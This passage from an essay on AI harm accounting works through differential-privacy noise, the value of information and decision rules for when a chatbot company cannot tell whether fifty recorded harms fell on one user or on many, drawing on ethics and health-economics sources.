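With ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the hidden data as without them. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Marta was a victim could be at most about 73% sure after seeing the published figure.

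How much this protects her depends on how the two versions may differ. If they differ by one harm event, the noise hides only that event, but if they differ by everything about one person, it hides whether that person is in the data at all. The EDPB makes the second kind of comparison when it asks whether a conclusion about an imaginary John Smith would still follow if all his records were removed, to test whether the conclusion relies on his data.

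The most common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that the hidden data can change the true figure. About 95% of the noise lies within three times the scale. With ε = 1, and at most fifty harm events per person, this gives:

| Published figure | What the noise hides | Δ | Scale | 95% of the noise lies within |
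|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people harmed | One person | 1 | 1 | ±3 |
| Number of harm events | One event | 1 | 1 | ±3 |
| Number of harm events | One person | 50 | 50 | ±150 |

The second row gives a repeat victim almost no protection. If one man accounts for all fifty missed doses, the published figure will be close to 50 with his data and close to zero without them. Anyone who knows that he is the only possible victim can tell from the figure that he was harmed. The limit on what the figure reveals about him is *e*⁵⁰ rather than *e*, which is too high to protect him in practice.

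The noise in the third row hides him, but it also hides a total of fifty. The count of people is much more useful, because with noise of about ±3 a reader can easily tell one victim from fifty.

But the company can use the smaller noise only if it has already grouped the events by person. If the man made his fifty requests from fifty accounts and the company treats each account as a person, removing him changes the count by fifty instead of one. The count of people is then wrong, and the noise is too small to provide the promised privacy. Counting events has the same problem, because the company can't be sure that nobody contributed more than fifty unless it knows which events came from the same person. Lowering the limit to five events per person would cut the noise scale from 50 to 5, but the company would need the same grouping to apply that limit and would undercount the events affecting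 the people harmed most.

When software matches sessions by content, removing one person can change the count of victims by more than one. Suppose one session resembles ten others that have nothing else in common, and the software treats all sessions linked in a chain as one person's. It counts one victim with that session in the data and ten without it. Removing a person who had only that session changes the count by nine, so noise of scale 1 doesn't hide her. The smaller noise is safe only if removing one person can't change how the software groups everyone else's sessions, as when each record carries a fixed code.

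Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If a company publishes a weekly count with ε = 1, the limits for someone who appears every week add up to ε = 52 over a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would need to add noise of scale 52 each week, or about ±156. That much noise would be negligible next to OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week, but it would hide the fifty missed doses.

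Differential privacy also protects only what the company publishes. The company still has a table on its servers showing which person suffered each harm. An employee or a thief can still get into that table, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

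## What should an AI system do when it cannot tell?

A company may not know whether fifty harms fell on one person or on many, and finding out may intrude on users' privacy more than the answer justifies. Many decisions don't depend on the answer. If a woman with a heart condition asks whether she can skip a pill, the chatbot should give her safe advice whether it has misled her fifty times before or never. If a man writes that he wants to die, the chatbot should respond to what he has just written. Engineers can also fix a fault that produces wrong dosing advice without knowing whom it hurt, unless they have to choose between that repair and another.

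The answer may matter a great deal for other decisions. Follow-up support may help only people whom the chatbot has harmed repeatedly. Compensation has to reach the right people, and a company that can't help every victim at once has to decide whom to help first.

### How much is the answer worth?

Suppose the company could have a pharmacist contact the holder of every account behind the fifty missed-dose records, at a total cost of 10 units. If one man missed all fifty doses, this would prevent 40 units of further harm. If fifty people missed one each, it would prevent only 2, because few of them would have missed another dose anyway. The company would gain 30 units in the first case and lose 8 in the second.

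If *p* is the probability that the records concern one person, the average gain is

40*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 10 = 38*p* − 8,

which is positive when *p* is above about 0.21. At a probability of 0.3, following up without any more information is worth 3.4 units on average. If the company could first learn the truth, it would follow up only when one man had missed all the doses, which would be worth 0.3 × 30 = 9. Learning the truth is therefore worth 9 − 3.4 = 5.6 units.

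Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, call this difference the expected value of perfect information and explain that it is the most any new information can be expected to gain. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to developing evidence for medical tests, describes this quantity as the chance of a wrong decision combined with its consequences. Here, the company has a 70% chance of wasting 8 units, and 0.7 × 8 is again 5.6. Both works are about health, so applying them to AI harms is an extrapolation, but the arithmetic is the same.

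If linking the records would take more than 5.6 units in lost privacy and staff time, the company shouldn't do it for this decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that this comparison requires measuring losses and benefits on the same scale, and there is no agreed rate for converting lost privacy into missed doses. The limit is still useful because the company can ask whether it would accept the intrusion even if the matching were perfect.

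Learning the answer is worth most when the company is almost undecided about whether to follow up. At a probability of 0.21, perfect information is worth about 6.3 units. At a probability of 0.9, it is worth only 0.8 units, because the company would follow up anyway and would probably be right.

Real matching gives less than perfect information. The table shows what less reliable software would be worth at a probability of 0.3.

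| Reports one person when it is one | Reports one person when it is fifty | Average gain | Value of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 30% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 30% | 3.4 | 0 |

The software in the last row provides some evidence. If it reports one person, the probability rises from 30% to 42%, and if it reports fifty, it falls to 23%. But both figures are above 21%, so the company would follow up either way, and would have intruded on people's privacy without changing its decision.

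Sometimes the company would do better to investigate something else. Suppose that, if one man missed all the doses, the follow-up is equally likely to prevent 80 units of harm or none. The average is still 40, so the earlier results hold. Learning whether the follow-up works would be worth 4.3 units, and the company could find out through a trial with volunteers, without linking anyone else's records. Jackson and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to one unknown at a time to decide which further data would most improve estimates of HIV prevalence in London.

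### Which mistake costs more?

For the follow-up, a false split is the more expensive error. If the company takes one man for fifty people, it gives up a gain of 30 units, but if it takes fifty people for one man, it wastes 8. Other responses have different costs:

| Response | Fifty people taken for one | One person taken for fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice in the current conversation | No effect | No effect |
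| Follow-up by a pharmacist | Wastes 8 units | Gives up 30 units |
| €100 for each missed dose | One person gets €5,000 and 49 get nothing | He gets €5,000, as he should |
| A letter listing the recipient's past harms | Reveals 49 other people's health problems | He gets fifty incomplete letters |
| Helping the worst-off victim first | Somebody harmed once may go first | He may wait behind people with smaller losses |

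The company therefore shouldn't use one list of links for every purpose. A 30% chance that the records concern one man is enough to justify the follow-up, but it would be reckless to send him a letter about all fifty harms. Human reviewers should start with the doubtful pairs of records for which the answer would change what the company does.

### Three ways to decide without knowing

One policy is to act on the most probable answer. If the probability that all the harms fell on one person is 0.3, they more likely fell on fifty people, so the company would not follow up and would give up an average gain of 3.4 units. At a probability of 0.49, it would still not follow up, and would give up an average gain of 10.6 units.

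This policy gets worse when there are more possibilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that fifty people missed one dose each, a 30% chance that one man missed all fifty, and a 30% chance that two people missed 25 each. Fifty people is the most probable answer, so the company would treat everyone as having missed one dose, despite a 60% chance that somebody missed at least 25.

Weighing every answer by its probability avoids this problem because it accounts for what is at stake. If the follow-up cost 3 units instead of 10, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 3%. If it cost 30, the probability would have to exceed 74%. A company that made many such decisions this way would do best on average if its probabilities were accurate, but matching software can get them badly wrong. If the company believed *p* was 0.3 when it was 0.1, it would lose an average of 4.2 units on every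 follow-up.

The third policy is to choose an option that is acceptable whichever answer is true. One version, called maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. Which option that is depends on whether the company counts the harm it fails to prevent. If it doesn't, following up could lose 8 units and doing nothing loses none, so maximin favours doing nothing. If it does, doing nothing could lose 40 units, while following up loses 10 whichever answer is true, so maximin favours following up.

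Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each choice with the best one the company could have made. The company would regret doing nothing by 30 units if one man had missed all the doses, and would regret following up by only 8 if fifty people had missed one each. Under this rule, it should therefore follow up. But the rule ignores probability, so the result would be the same even if there were only a 1% chance that the records concerned one man.

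Looking for another response is more promising. Suppose an automatic message with a pharmacist's number costs 1 unit and prevents 15 units of harm if one man is affected, or 2 if fifty people are. It does some good in both cases, and with a 0.3 probability that it is one man, it is worth 4.9 units on average, more than the full follow-up. Having this option also reduces the value of perfect information from 5.6 to 4.8. A sensible company would look for responses like this before deciding whether to link anything, and then weigh the remaining options by probability.

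### Known victims and unknown ones

Weighing outcomes by probability also raises a moral problem when the company knows that somebody will suffer badly but not who. Suppose two faults threaten the same fifty users, each with a well-being of 100, and the company can repair only one fault. The first will lower one user's well-being by 50 units, and nobody can predict whose. The second will lower every user's by 1.1 units. Each user's expected loss is 1 unit from the first fault and 1.1 from the second, so repairing the second gives everybody better prospects. But on the square-root scale used earlier for the priority view, the company should repair the first, because the single large loss counts as 2.93 and the fifty smaller ones together count as 2.76.

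In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare argues that a theory is mistaken if it rejects the option that is best in expectation for everyone in such cases. *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of his book, describes a rower who can save one person on the left in three hours or a different person on the right in two and a half. If each person is equally likely to be on either side, going right is better in expectation for everyone, and Hare thinks the rower should prefer it.

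A good reply on behalf of the unlucky user uses an objection to a related view, which gives priority to people with low expected welfare. Stefánsson discusses this view in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. Critics object that it can recommend a choice we know we would reverse if we had more information. A company that gives priority to the worse off would make such a choice if it left the first fault unrepaired. It knows that it would repair that fault after learning the victim's name, whoever he was, so it hardly needs to learn the name first.

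In practice, people may still pay more attention to a victim they can identify. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) quote the economist Thomas Schelling's contrast between a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation and the extra deaths that will follow if hospitals deteriorate. The public sends the girl money, but few people do anything about the hospitals. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible explanations by asking people to judge the importance of preventing various deaths. The explanation that mattered most was the share of an endangered group that a rescue could save. For example, the 120 people killed in a plane crash are a tiny share of the millions who fly, but they may be everyone on board.

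A company could make its victims seem more or less important by choosing which group to compare them with. Fifty victims are a negligible share of 800 million users, but they could be most of the people who asked about a particular drug. Jenni and Loewenstein warn that the choice of group is often arbitrary.

A victim doesn't need a name to count as identified. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) accepts a minimal form of identification, and Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, reported that people gave more help when the victim had been determined, even if they learned nothing about that person. If so, linking fifty records to "user 4127" might make staff more generous. But the evidence for such effects is shaky. A 2024 attempt to replicate a related 2007 study found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and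 callousness*.

Stefánsson defends some priority for identified people. In his main example, a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or raise the survival chances of a hundred others by almost one percentage point each. Either choice saves about one life on average. Stefánsson argues that raising someone's chance of survival usually matters more when the chance is low. If we value each chance of survival at its square root, rescuing the trapped miner counts as 1, while raising a hundred miners' chances from 90% to 91% counts as about 0.53 in total. The priority has limits, so the company should still choose the safety improvements if they would save a million lives on average. His argument concerns survival and similarly serious matters, so it could apply to a heart patient in danger but probably not to fifty mild headaches.

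If "chance" means probability given what the company knows, the argument has an odd consequence. Before the company links its records, each user seems to have a small chance of being in serious danger. Afterwards, one man clearly has a large one. A company that wanted to keep chances equal would then have a reason to pay to keep the records unlinked. Stefánsson avoids most of this problem by using objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. A man who has missed fifty doses is in the same danger whether or not the company links his records. Privacy can be a good reason not to link them, but wanting to avoid discovering a victim with a strong claim is not.

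### Asking the person

A company can have the chatbot ask, "Has this happened to you before?" instead of searching its records. If the only possibilities are one man with fifty missed doses and fifty people with one each, a single honest answer shows which is true. This works without the person giving a name or the company linking any conversations.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding when an AI assistant should ask a question. The assistant estimates how likely each possible situation is, simulates the answers a user might give, and calculates how much the answers to each question would improve its decision on average. It asks the most valuable question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts without asking. The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and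 online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the assistant's confidence fell below a threshold, which developers had to adjust for each task and for how much a question burdened the user.

Nobody in these tests had to admit anything painful. Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, based on the user's time and effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar assistant but measures the burden in words, with no penalty up to a limit and a rising one beyond it. By that measure, the penalty for "Has he hit you before?" is no larger than the penalty for "Do you want an aisle seat?" A company that used either method to find repeat victims would have to add a penalty for distress and lost privacy.

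The second assistant's simulated users also answered according to what they truly wanted, but real people's answers may be inaccurate. A man who missed many doses may be embarrassed to say so, or fear that the company will close his account. Someone with a delusion may sincerely deny any harm, and others may falsely claim repeated harm to get compensation. On a shared account, the wrong person may answer.

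In the follow-up example, an honest answer is worth 5.6 units. If half of repeat victims denied the repeated harm and everyone else told the truth, the answer would be worth only 1.1. If instead a fifth of one-time victims falsely claimed repeated harm, the answer would still be worth about 4.5. The company should therefore worry more about denials when it offers a phone call from a pharmacist, and about false claims when it offers money.

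People in a crisis may also feel that they have to answer the chatbot's question to get help, and a woman whose husband reads her messages may be in danger if her answer stays on the screen. The chatbot should give urgent help first, make clear that the question is optional, and not treat silence as a "no". It could also explain how to report repeated harm later, which would let people choose a safer time, though the company would hear from fewer of them.

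Asking doesn't work for most third parties, such as the teacher fifty pupils wrote about. The chatbot could ask the pupils whom they meant, but they may lie to protect themselves, and the company can't ask the teacher until it knows who she is.
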